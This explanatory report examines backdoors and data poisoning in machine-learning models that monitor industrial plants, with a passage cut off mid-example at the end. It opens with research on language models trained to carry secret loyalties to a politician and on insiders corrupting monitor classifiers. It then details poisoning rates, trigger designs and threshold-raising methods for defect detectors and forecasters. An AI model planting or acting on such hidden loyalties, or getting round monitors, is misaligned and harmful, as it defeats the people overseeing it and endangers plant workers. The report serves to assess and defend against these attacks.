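A model with a secret loyalty in the full sense would pursue someone's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger or disclosing the loyalty. This full form is a forecast. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term more broadly for any undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. Forethought's summary of that work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, explains that these loyalties vary in how many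 situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. An ordinary back door is narrow in both respects because the attacker fixes the trigger and the action in advance.

Lamerton and Roger gave three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, a fairly narrow loyalty to one politician. They trained the models to encourage users who already held extreme views to act on them when this would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. But the researchers had chosen the condition that triggered the loyalty, and the models only had to respond in a conversation, without making plans of their own.

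These results are one reason to take the forecast seriously. Another is that fine-tuning often generalises beyond its examples, so an attacker might not need examples of every situation in which the model should help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. Kwon and colleagues also report that a widely deployed model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model in public use can defer to one person, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

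The main reason for doubt is that a loyalty is much harder to teach than a trigger. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a model learned an ordinary back door almost perfectly from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took far more training and still activated only about 70% of the time. The loyalty was also hard to confine to the right person, and when they left out the counterexamples, the model favoured other politicians in about a fifth of the relevant tests. A commenter on the online essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that teaching a model to pursue a goal in general may take substantially more data than linking a trigger to an action, even if nobody checks the data. If so, an insider would have more data to hide.

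The model would also need to work out for itself what would help its principal and when to act. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to do this, but may acquire them in the near future. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* predicts that the danger will become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

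Close monitoring could restrict such a model to subtle, low-stakes actions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. But an insider with access to the training process could also tamper with the monitor. The classifier that Bowers and colleagues corrupted with 32 examples was such a monitor.

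## Can a back door make a monitoring system miss a real defect?

Back doors have made models miss real damage in laboratory tests and simulations, but none of the experiments below took place in a working plant. The models classify or measure a condition, such as whether an engine is close to failure or the size of a crack. In most of the experiments, the researchers added the trigger digitally to stored data. Producing the trigger physically is harder because its effect has to pass through a structure, a sensor and the signal processing before it reaches the model.

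### An object on a metal plate

Structural health monitoring uses sensors fixed to a rail, bridge or piece of equipment to find damage. Earlier security research in this field, such as *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021), dealt with altered inputs to finished models. *SHM*, which the French research institute CEA-List published in June 2026, describes a back door.

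The researchers attached piezoelectric sensors to a metal plate. These convert voltage into vibration and back, so one can send a wave through the plate while others record it. A defect scatters part of the wave, and a neural network uses the recordings to estimate the defect's position and radius. The trigger, an object placed on the plate, was meant to make the network report a real defect as too small to matter.

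According to the team's slides from a Paris workshop in September 2025, *Deceiving Defect Detection*, the clean training data consisted of 1,810 simulated and 272 measured examples. For each example, the researchers added a copy with the trigger and a recorded radius of zero, so half the training data was poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if the estimated radius fell below 1 mm, the size below which a defect would need no intervention.

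The attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with a fixed digital trigger, 85.7% with a varying digital trigger, and only 51.8% with a real object on the plate. The object made the network underestimate every defect, but almost half of the estimates stayed above 1 mm. On clean data, the poisoned networks located defects as well as the original did, but their average radius error was up to 2.06 mm, compared with 1.51 mm for the original.

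Even the original error is larger than the 1 mm threshold, so an untampered network would probably report some small defects as harmless with no trigger on the plate. A success rate that includes those cases overstates the effect of the trigger.

CEA-List now reports success in more than 80% of physical tests and more than 90% of digital ones, but doesn't explain the improvement. Based on the slides, it may come from an algorithm the team planned to try, which better balances the clean and poisoned parts of training. It may also come from where the object was placed, because the team had concluded that an attacker who knows where to put it can achieve a high success rate. If the newer results cover only well-placed objects, they aren't comparable with the 51.8%.

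The experiment has not yet been through full peer review. According to the Workshop on Machine Learning Security's *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems* (2025), the organising committee reviewed the submissions, and one of the two organisers worked at CEA, CEA-List's parent organisation. CEA-List says the team has since consolidated the results and aims to submit a paper to a leading conference.

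CORDIS's *Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's summary of the project behind the work, says the team also used defensive retraining to make the model detect defects correctly again. The summary doesn't say whether the defenders already knew the trigger, which would have made the repair much easier.

### Why a real object is harder than an edited signal

A digital trigger replaces part of the stored image with a fixed pattern and leaves the rest alone, so the network receives the same pattern every time. An object on the plate scatters the wave, just as a defect does. In simplified form:

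*change in the recorded wave = effect of the defect + effect of the object + effect of each on the other*

Editing stored data leaves out the last term, which on the plate changes with the positions of the defect and the object. According to the slides, the attack failed when either the defect or the object blocked the other's effect on the wave, and worked when both were far enough from the ring of sensors.

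The interaction interfered with training too. The triggered copies still carried the defect's true position, but the object had distorted the wave, so they taught the network something about position that conflicted with the clean examples. The researchers responded by changing the training objective so that triggered examples counted only towards the radius:

*total loss = (position error + β × radius error) on clean examples + γ × β × (radius error on triggered examples)*

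Here β and γ are weights that the researchers chose. An insider who could only edit the data couldn't make this change, because it is in the training code.

Image triggers can also fail when they are out of place. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, planted a back door with a small square in one corner of photographs 32 pixels wide. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. They then randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and this back door kept working when they flipped or shrank the test images. It also worked on printed images photographed from different distances, whereas the original failed. An attacker can therefore train a back door to tolerate some variation, but has to anticipate what kind.

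On a real structure, temperature adds variation because it changes how waves travel. *A novel interpretable domain adaptive framework for robust damage detection* (Rezazadeh, 2026) describes several existing procedures for correcting guided-wave measurements for temperature. Such a correction might weaken a trigger or make it more consistent. Background noise and the contact between the object and the surface would probably vary too.

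Untampered models also perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. In *WaveGraphNet*, Sharma, Bharade and Fink (2026) warn that a network trained on damage in only a few places may do well there but not elsewhere. A missed defect in a new position could therefore simply result from too little training data.

### Light on a weld and false labels on steel

Cameras avoid the interference between waves, but the trigger's position still matters. In *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) filmed the laser welding of thin stainless-steel sheets and stretched the sheets during welding to make some crack. A network trained to spot the cracks classified 99.3% of clean frames correctly.

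The trigger was a spot of light, which a badly placed lamp could produce by accident. The cracks were real, but the researchers simulated the light by brightening the stored images. In each version of the attack, they altered one of twelve training videos. They either relabelled cracked frames as uncracked or added the light to uncracked frames and left the labels correct.

| | False labels | Correct labels |
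|---|---|---|
| Share of training frames altered | 2% | 40% |
| Cracked frames missed, light in the centre | 94% | 95% |
| Cracked frames missed, light in a corner | 46% to 67% | 50% to 86% |
| Accuracy on clean frames, light in the centre | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The two poisoning rates differ so much because a crack lasts about 200 frames in a video of nearly 4,000. The version with correct labels worked poorly at first, and Turner and colleagues had met the same difficulty with ordinary photographs. Huo and colleagues got around this problem by changing the contrast of the altered frames, which made the normal features harder to learn.

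A network that misses most cracked frames can still detect the crack. In the example that Huo and colleagues plot for the false-label attack, the network raised the alarm at frame 1,532 without the light and at frame 1,654 with it. At 778 frames per second, that is a delay of about 0.16 seconds, in which the laser moved about 2.6 mm. A system meant to correct the weld immediately would react too late, but an inspector reviewing the alarms afterwards would still know about the crack.

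The test material also seems limited. Nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/175, which suggests that the test set had 175 cracked frames, roughly the number in a single video. A bright spot can hide a crack even from an untampered network, especially if it falls on the crack. To isolate the effect of the poisoning, a tester would have to compare the poisoned and untampered networks under the same light.

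*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, compares poisoned labels with poisoned images. The researchers trained a popular object detector on industrial photographs and tried to make it misjudge a defect's criticality or size, or miss the defect. Poisoned labels could cause significant errors in size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data altered. Poisoned images had little effect even when they made up more than half of a class.

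In object detection, a label is usually a class and a box around the defect. Someone who consistently draws the boxes too small could teach the detector to underestimate the size of every defect, much as relabelling borderline windows raised the alarm limit for every pump in the earlier example.

### Readings from machines and power grids

Many industrial monitors use time series, which are sequences of readings such as vibration, temperature or voltage. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) tested several kinds of trigger on this type of data. On heartbeat recordings, one network was 93.9% accurate on clean data before poisoning. Poisoning with a fixed pattern reduced this to 88.9%, and the trigger worked only 55.6% of the time. A trigger made by a second network, trained for the purpose, worked every time and left clean accuracy at 92.3%. Results were similar on a dataset of earthquake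 signals. A buyer who knew the original accuracy might notice a five-point drop, but could easily attribute a drop of less than two points to chance.

*TimeGuard* (2026) notes that earlier work on back doors in time-series classification has mostly used physiological signals, such as heartbeats, or activity signals. The results may not apply to a gearbox, whose vibration changes with speed and load.

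*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) comes closer to industrial use, with a study of simulated aircraft engines. Several participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and the attack poisons that training. The trigger is a single temperature reading at the end of the recording, 3.5 standard deviations below normal. It made the model classify engines as "not faulty" with an average success rate of 94.9%, while the error in the model's estimates of remaining life stayed almost the same.

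The reading was unusual but physically possible. It came from a sensor the model already relied on, and a cool engine is less likely to be near failure. The poisoning may therefore have exaggerated a relationship that the model would have learned anyway. The same reading might also make an untampered model more likely to predict "not faulty". If so, a single bad sensor could make it miss a defect without an attacker.

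A back door in a model that locates power grid faults could send a repair crew to the wrong part of the grid, even though the operator would still get an alarm. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) describes an attack on a model that identifies which of 86 locations has a fault. The trigger altered just one measurement, within the physical constraints on the sensors. With 2% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the model assigned most test faults to the location the attacker had chosen.

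A more recent preprint describes an attack that is less convincing as a practical threat. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) poisoned a model that detects abnormal voltages on a simulated grid. They report success with 10% of the training data poisoned, and accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%. But their attacker has to pass the live measurements through a trigger-generating network before they reach the model. Anyone who can rewrite live measurements could often replace them with normal-looking ones, without a back door.

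### A trigger inside the chip

A back door's trigger can be a hardware fault during the model's calculations rather than something in its input. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a back door in small image classifiers running on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer common in embedded devices. As the classifier processes an image, each layer produces a grid of intermediate values called a feature map. An electromagnetic pulse near the chip, or a brief disturbance of its power supply, can change one of those values.

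The researchers taught the classifier to react to that change by overwriting one intermediate value while it processed 10% of the training examples, and changing the labels of those examples to the attacker's class. The classifier still recognised 99.4% of clean handwritten digits. The researchers also planted a similar back door without any training data, by editing the weights of a finished classifier. A single fault of this kind did not affect an untampered classifier.

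The hard part is causing the right fault:

*chance of success per attempt = chance of the right fault × chance that the fault sets off the back door*

In the test on heavily optimised code of the kind used in real devices, a pulse caused the right fault 13% of the time, and that fault always set off the back door. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts should succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), close to the 76% that Hommes and colleagues measured. In other tests, pulses caused the right fault between 6% and 34% of the time, and in some cases disturbing the power supply worked almost every time.

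This kind of back door would complicate an investigation. If an embedded monitor missed a defect and engineers replayed the stored sensor recording through the same model, the model would give the correct answer, because the trigger was never in the recording. Detection methods that look for triggers in the input have the same problem. Hommes and colleagues tried four, and none found the deepest version of the back door in a classifier of small photographs. Protecting the hardware can help. When the researchers made the chip carry out one vulnerable copying step twice and compare the results, none of 500 single pulses succeeded.

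The experiments used digits and small photographs on laboratory boards, and the researchers had modified the software to signal when the targeted calculation began. They did not test vibration or pressure data. An attacker would also need a tampered model in the device and, later, physical access to the device. A maintenance contractor might have that access, but a remote data supplier would not. Some failed attempts reset the chip, so a plant that logs and investigates unexplained restarts might notice those attempts.

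### What a working plant would change

A structure in service is far more cluttered than a test plate. Clamps, tools, insulation and dirt could disturb a wave, and one of them might resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the back door by accident. That could reveal the tampering or hide a defect when no attacker was present. The CEA-List experiment used one plate, and its published results don't include a trial on a structure in service.

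These studies also don't test a trigger against independent sensors of different types. The engine model combines several readings, but the attack changes only one of them, and the same model interprets them all. A plant might compare the wave-based estimate with a separate strain gauge or a manual ultrasonic inspection. An object that fools the wave-based network would not necessarily affect the other measurement, and a disagreement would give an engineer a reason to look more closely. This protection is weaker if the same insider can alter the data or settings for both systems.

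Tests on fixed datasets also can't show whether a back door would keep working as the equipment ages and the model is retrained. Over several years, sensors drift, the adhesive that holds them can weaken, and the structure itself changes. A trigger that worked at installation might stop working, or routine retraining on fresh data might weaken it, but an insider who contributes to the retraining data could renew it. A convincing trial would have to follow the same equipment through real wear and at least one model update.

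The researchers in these studies also controlled their own data and did not have to hide anything from colleagues. Even a basic review would easily find some of the poisoning. In the CEA-List experiment, half of the training examples had a defect radius of exactly zero, which would stand out in a chart of the recorded sizes. An engineer who opened the relabelled weld video would see cracks in frames marked as sound. An insider could try to spread the changes out or use less obvious labels, but these experiments don't show how well the attacks would then work.

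## Can poisoned data change what a plant model treats as normal or predicts?

Many plant models learn how a plant usually behaves rather than a list of defects. An anomaly detector learns only from normal operation, and a forecasting model learns how measurements usually develop to predict the next ones. In experiments on recorded data, researchers have used poisoned data to change both kinds of model, but two closely related studies of anomaly detectors reached nearly opposite conclusions.

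### How an autoencoder learns what is normal

A common type of anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs an approximation of it. Suppose an autoencoder receives a water tank's inflow, outflow, valve position and water level every second. Its first half, the encoder, compresses a short stretch of these readings into a code with fewer numbers. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the readings from the code. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the rebuilt readings match the originals as closely as possible.

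The code is too small to store every reading separately, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as the level rising whenever inflow exceeds outflow. If the level sensor reports a falling level while the tank is filling, the network rebuilds those readings badly. The detector compares the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the measured and rebuilt readings, with a threshold.

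*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes a typical detector. At each moment, the detector takes the largest error across all the sensors. It raises an alarm only if that error stays above the threshold for a whole time window, so a single spike doesn't cause a false alarm.

Plants change over time, so operators retrain these detectors on recent data. Kravchik and colleagues cite research on two recordings made at different times in the same test plant. The data had drifted so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless. If abnormal readings get into the new training data, training reduces their reconstruction error, as it does for normal readings. The threshold can also rise if software recalculates it from the same data.

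### How abnormal windows raise the threshold

In an invented example, the reconstruction errors of normal windows average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Software sets the alarm threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations, which is 1.6. A sticking valve produces errors that average 2.0 with the same standard deviation, so the detector catches it about 98% of the time.

Someone then adds recordings of the sticking valve to the training data, so that they make up 10% of the windows. The mean error rises to 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, now includes the gap between the two groups:

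*variance = 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.0 − 1.0)² = 0.13*

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.36, and the new threshold is 1.1 + 3 × 0.36, or about 2.18. An event with an error of 2.0 no longer sets off the alarm, and the detector misses the sticking valve about 82% of the time. Most of the threshold's increase comes from the wider spread, since the mean rose by only 0.1. If about 6% of the windows had been abnormal, the threshold would have reached 2.0.

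The effect also depends on the rule for setting the threshold. The table compares three rules that all give a threshold of 1.6 on clean data. The percentile rule sets the threshold so that only 0.135% of the training windows exceed it. The median rule replaces the mean and standard deviation with figures based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can barely change.

| Share of abnormal windows | Mean plus three standard deviations | Percentile rule | Median rule |
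|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1% | 1.68 | 2.22 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 2.18 | 2.44 | 1.71 |

With the percentile rule, making 1% of the windows abnormal is enough to hide most sticking valves, because the threshold is determined by the few largest errors, which now all come from the abnormal windows.

A plant can reduce the risk by retraining only on windows that raised no alarm. That would exclude nearly all the windows centred on 2.0, but milder abnormal data could still get through. If 10% of the accepted windows had errors of about 1.5, the first rule would raise the threshold from 1.6 to about 1.78, and the next retraining would accept windows with errors up to that limit. Engineers would need to compare each threshold with the original to see the full increase, because comparing it only with the previous one would show a small change each time.

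These calculations assume that the model stays fixed. In practice, retraining also changes the weights, and the model gets better at rebuilding the abnormal readings. Its errors on those readings fall, so the threshold rises less than in the example, but the event also produces a smaller error and is harder to detect.

### Two studies of the same water plant

Kravchik and his colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the threshold stays fixed and retraining changes the model. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) concluded that autoencoders resist poisoning, but in the 2021 study, poisoning them worked most of the time. Both studies used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36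 staged attacks. In one attack, a false low reading from a level sensor makes the controller keep filling a tank until it overflows.

The attacker in these studies wants the detector to miss such a false reading later, so they poison its training data by falsifying the same sensor during normal operation. The controller and the detector receive the same false values. Retraining uses only data that raise no alarm, so the poisoned readings must stay below the alarm threshold. The retrained detector must also not raise false alarms on normal data. The attack needs no separate trigger because the detector learns to accept the false reading itself.

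Both studies also assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues justify this by noting that states often sponsor attacks on industrial control systems. The assumption also fits an insider who maintains the detector and has access to a sensor.

The researchers generated the poisoned data with two algorithms. The simpler one, interpolation, creates signals between normal operation and the planned false signal and keeps those the detector accepts. The other, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training process to estimate how changes in the training data would affect the detector's error on the planned signal.

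Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the staged attacks but could not hide any at full size. In one, the false level reading was 1.8 times the highest value in the training data. When they made the false signals smaller, poisoning worked for four of the ten. One of the four is a weak success because the smaller signal already produced an error below the threshold before poisoning. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors or actuators to the model stopped the other three.

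They suggest that the laws of physics protect such a detector, because a false level reading has to agree with the readings from the flow, the valve and the pump. They also suggest that the network was too small to learn the false signal without getting worse at reconstructing normal data.

Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the same ten attacks on detectors that process sequences of four different lengths, for a total of 28 combinations. Using 1 to 39 poisoned samples, the interpolation algorithm succeeded in 25 combinations and back-gradient optimisation in 20. The attack that was hardest to hide lowered the reported level by a millimetre per second. One or two poisoned samples were enough to hide it at the original threshold, but with the threshold halved, neither algorithm could hide it from detectors that used the longer sequences.

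The size of the false signals may be one reason the results differ. In the 2020 study, many recorded signals lay far outside the training data. The 2021 study made similar changes to normal data, because the researchers couldn't reconstruct the true readings behind the recorded signals. No change was larger than the full width of the sensor's normal range. Tests on artificial signals support this explanation, since false values within the normal range were much easier to hide than values beyond it.

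But size may not explain everything. Two of the attacks involved the same four sensors and actuators in both studies, yet poisoning failed in 2020, even with smaller false signals, and succeeded in 2021. The studies also measured attack size differently and prepared and trained their models differently, so the published results can't show which difference mattered. The 2021 results do show that a few related sensors may not protect a detector, although an assessor who relied on the 2020 paper might expect them to.

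Kravchik and colleagues tested three ways to make poisoning harder:

- Lowering the threshold increased the number of poisoned samples the attacker needed and made some attacks fail. On the SWaT data, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms.
- Using longer sequences also helped, at a small cost in ordinary detection. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.846 with the shortest sequences to 0.824 with the longest.
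- Running two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long ones, helped most against large false signals. For the larger of two attacks on an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 or 5 poisoned samples to fool either detector alone, but 62 to fool both.

The third method delayed the attack but did not prevent it, and the researchers did not test it on the water plant data. Delay can still help, because operators have more time to notice something odd and ordinary changes in the process may undo the poisoning.

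Neither study tested an attacker who controls several sensors. Kravchik and colleagues warn that redundant sensors protect against faults but not necessarily against tampering, because they often share a location and supplier. The studies also didn't test an insider who edits stored training data. Such an insider could bypass the live detector and add readings that would have set off its alarm. Both studies replayed recorded data, and neither included a trial on the test plant.

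### Forecasts that follow an attacker's pattern

A forecasting model uses recent readings to predict the next ones, and an operator might use it to plan electricity generation or decide when to fill a tank. The model is trained to predict the later part of each recording from the earlier part. Someone who can edit the recordings can therefore insert a trigger and, immediately after it, the false readings they want the model to learn to predict.

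In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the first back door of this kind for models that forecast several related quantities at once. They poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the measured quantities in five public datasets. Each trigger lasted four time steps, and the false pattern after it lasted seven. The models predicted 12 steps from the previous 12.

The table shows average errors for three forecasting models. The last two columns give the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The units differ between datasets, so the rows can't be compared.

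| Dataset | Forecast error, clean training | Forecast error, poisoned training | Distance from attacker's pattern, clean training | Distance from attacker's pattern, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
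| Electricity (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, triggered forecasts followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as ordinary forecasts followed the real traffic. Poisoning had little effect on ordinary forecasts, except on the weather data, where they became a third more accurate. The attack shouldn't improve a model that much, so results may vary widely between training runs.

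The table overstates the effect of the trigger itself, because the cleanly trained models received inputs without a trigger. The trigger's special design also accounts for only part of the effect. On the first traffic dataset, a random trigger reduced the distance from 35.62 to 21.99, compared with 17.52 for the designed trigger.

Lin and colleagues also found that the moments a clean model predicted worst were the easiest to poison. In a plant, these might be start-ups or unusual operating conditions. Engineers reviewing the data would expect odd readings at such times, so they might not question altered ones.

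The attack, which later papers call *BackTime*, works over short forecasts. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from 12 steps to as many as 720, but they assumed a stronger attacker who controls the training process as well as the data, such as a contractor that trains models for customers. They poisoned 10% of the training examples by default and tested six forecasting models on seven datasets covering electricity, weather and exchange rates. The forecasts' average distance from the attacker's pattern was 0.288, compared with 0.673 for *BackTime*, while the error on clean data rose by an average of only 0.7%.

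The attack weakened over longer forecasts. In a test with one model and one electricity dataset, the distance between the forecast and the pattern grew from 0.336 at 96 steps to 0.505 at 720 steps. The back door still had a large effect at 720 steps, where a clean model's distance was 0.960, but the forecast no longer followed the pattern closely.

The trigger in this attack can be in a different quantity from the one whose forecast it changes. Xiang and colleagues spread it over two related inputs. For example, an operator who received a suspicious forecast of a transformer's oil temperature and checked only past oil temperatures might miss part of the trigger, which could be in the electrical load readings.

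The false pattern can also appear later in the forecast. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, trained triggers that control when the pattern begins, with a different delay for each quantity. They used the same poisoning rates as BackTime on five datasets. The forecasts again covered 12 steps and the pattern takes up seven, so the delay can be at most five. The start of such a forecast could be accurate, so an operator who compared it with the first few measurements might trust the rest.

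On the weather data, the two versions of this attack missed the attacker's pattern by an average of 3.48 and 3.68, compared with 23.22 for BackTime. The improvement was much smaller on most other datasets, and one version did slightly worse than BackTime on an electricity dataset. The comparison also favours the new attack, because each BackTime trigger was trained for a single fixed delay while the test used random ones. Liu and colleagues don't include a cleanly trained model in their main comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the poisoning reduced accuracy.

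### When a small forecast error does more damage

The attacks above try to push the forecast into a simple shape, such as a cone or an upward trend, and the researchers measure how closely the forecast follows it. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor measure of harm. They study local electricity networks whose operators use forecasts of distributed energy, such as solar power, to decide how to run the network. A forecast error at midday might be harmless, while a smaller one in the evening might leave the operator short of power.

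GridTroj, an attack developed by Chen and colleagues, chooses the false forecast for its effect on the operator's decisions. The attacker looks for the part of the forecast that most affects operating costs or other losses, and starts from patterns in real data so that the result looks physically plausible. Chen and colleagues tested GridTroj on three network-operation tasks and report that it caused more disruption than earlier attacks. In one comparison, it caused a larger operating loss than BackTime even though its forecast deviated less.

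Average forecast error is therefore a weak safety test. An assessor would learn more by feeding the forecasts into the scheduling software the operator uses and measuring how much worse the resulting decisions are. This would show which forecast errors the plant can't tolerate, but not whether the model has a back door.

### Finding and removing the forecasting back doors

Lin and colleagues tested whether two anomaly detectors, which a plant might rely on to catch altered data, could detect their attack, BackTime. The detectors' ROC-AUC scores were between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means perfect separation of clean and altered data. Xiang and colleagues later tested the same two detectors on different data and found BackTime easier to detect, with average scores of 0.60 to 0.80 on three electricity datasets. The detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63 on Xiang and colleagues'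 own attack.

Low scores can also mean that a detector works poorly in general. To check this, Xiang and colleagues shifted the readings at the trigger's position by three standard deviations, and the detectors scored 0.63 to 1.00. So the detectors could usually detect a crude change, but not a trigger based on fragments of real data. A range check would probably miss the trigger too, because training kept its values close to the limits of past readings.

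Retraining a finished model on clean data weakened the back door, but only a large amount of data came close to removing it. Retraining on 5% of the original training data removed between 18% and 52% of the effect on three datasets, while retraining on half removed between 85% and 95%. A customer who outsourced training to save computing costs would have to redo much of it. The model's accuracy on clean data stayed close to normal in both cases, so the customer couldn't use it to tell whether the retraining had worked.

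These attacks could also affect anomaly detection, although none of the four forecasting studies tests this. Some detectors predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the measurements differ from the prediction. If a trigger made such a detector predict the readings that a fault produces, the measurements during that fault would match the prediction and the detector would not raise an alarm.

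### One model at many plants

All the models above learned from the data they were meant to monitor or predict. A time-series foundation model instead learns from a large collection of recordings from many sources, and a plant can then use it to forecast its own measurements without retraining. This is attractive where a site has little data, such as a new plant or one with few recorded faults.

Using the model without retraining removes one of the risks described above, because false readings from the plant's sensors can't change the model's weights. But if engineers build an anomaly detector on the model, they may still set the alarm threshold from local recordings. The threshold example above assumed a fixed model, so it applies here.

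Poisoning at the supplier is the larger concern. If someone poisoned the collection of recordings or altered the finished weights, every plant that installed the model would receive the same back door. A site could check all its own data and find nothing wrong. The site also wouldn't do the local training on clean data that might otherwise weaken the back door. Two monitors built on the same model might share the back door, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the equipment is sound.

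The closest direct test in this literature concerns classification. Xiang and colleagues describe BackTransfer, an earlier attack that planted a back door in a pretrained time-series classifier and used a triangular wave as the trigger. The back door carried over to other tasks, as did those in the poisoned image encoders described earlier.

None of the forecasting studies above attacked a foundation model. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude forecasting models based on language models, and Liu and colleagues mention time-series foundation models only as a recent development. The risk to plants is therefore inferred from attacks on smaller forecasting models, pretrained classifiers, and foundation models for text and images.

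A back door may not work equally well at every plant, because plants record at different rates and use different sensors, and software usually rescales the readings before the model receives them. A trigger that depends on an exact value or duration might work at one site and fail at another, while one that depends on the general shape of a signal might still work. The experiments on text also don't show how many poisoned recordings it would take to create a back door in a time-series model.

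A supplier could begin to test this by planting a known, harmless trigger in a copy of its model and trying it on recordings from several plants. The test should include plants whose data the model has never seen, apply the usual local rescaling, and cover the model both before and after customer fine-tuning.

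## When does a corrupted sensor reading lead to an accident?

A misreading leads to an accident only if the plant is in a dangerous state, or moving towards one, and nothing else intervenes in time. It makes little difference at this stage whether a sensor reported a false value or a poisoned model misinterpreted a true one. The model's job matters more, because it determines which other safeguards remain.

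### What else has to fail

| Role of the model | What a misreading does | What else must fail before anyone gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance planning | Postpones a repair | Routine inspections, alarms and the automatic shutdown, over weeks or months |
| Advice to an operator | Suggests the wrong action, or none | The operator's own judgement, then the alarms and the shutdown |
| Alarm | Leaves the operator unaware of a fault | Other alarms, inspection rounds and the shutdown |
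| Control | Moves the plant towards danger | The alarms and the shutdown |
| Part of a safety function | Prevents or delays the shutdown | Any last barrier, such as a relief valve or a containment wall |

Maintenance planning gives people the most time to notice a mistake, but planners can overlook the danger. Joint guidance from CISA and its partners includes a hypothetical assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early. A back door would more likely hide a failing generator. The assessment's measures of success include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and a model that wrongly postponed repairs could improve both figures for a while.

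An operator can reject a model's advice but needs other information to judge it, so one who sees only the model's summary provides little independent protection. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it.

A model that controls equipment can cause a dangerous state as well as fail to detect one. For example, it could overfill a tank, as the controller did in one of the staged attacks on the test water plant. CISA advises caution with such systems because problems can escalate before operators notice, and it recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

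### Protection layers and common causes

Engineers use several layers of protection against a serious hazard. For the pump that moves flammable liquid, one layer might be a model that detects bearing wear from vibration and alerts the operator. Another might be a temperature switch on the bearing housing that cuts power to the motor. A layer is independent if it can prevent the accident by itself and is not disabled by whatever disables the other layers. The switch is independent if it has its own wiring and its own way of stopping the motor.

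Redundancy means duplicating equipment so that one failure doesn't disable a layer. Suppose a plant installs three vibration monitors and stops the pump when at least two report a fault. If each misses 1% of faults and the misses are unrelated, at least two miss the same fault only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three run the same poisoned model, a trigger that reaches all three sensors can make them all miss the fault.

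A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards, such as the failure of a shared power supply or a technician miscalibrating every sensor in the same way. Even when only a small share of failures have a common cause, they can account for most of the cases in which all the safeguards fail together. Suppose two channels each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If one in ten of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, the figure rises to about 0.11%.

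With machine learning, the shared cause of failure can be a model, a training set or a data supplier. Two companies might train different networks on the same recordings, from which someone had removed every example of a rare lubrication failure. The networks would run on separate computers and share no code, yet both might miss that failure. The wiring diagram would show two independent channels, so to find the connection, an assessor would have to trace where each channel's training data came from and who could change it.

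### The accident rate with and without a trigger

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a pump's bearing fails dangerously once every ten years on average. Engineers call such a failure a demand because a safeguard must respond to it. The warning model misses 1% of demands, and the operator always responds correctly to a warning. If there is no warning, an automatic shutdown should stop the pump, but it fails 1% of the time.

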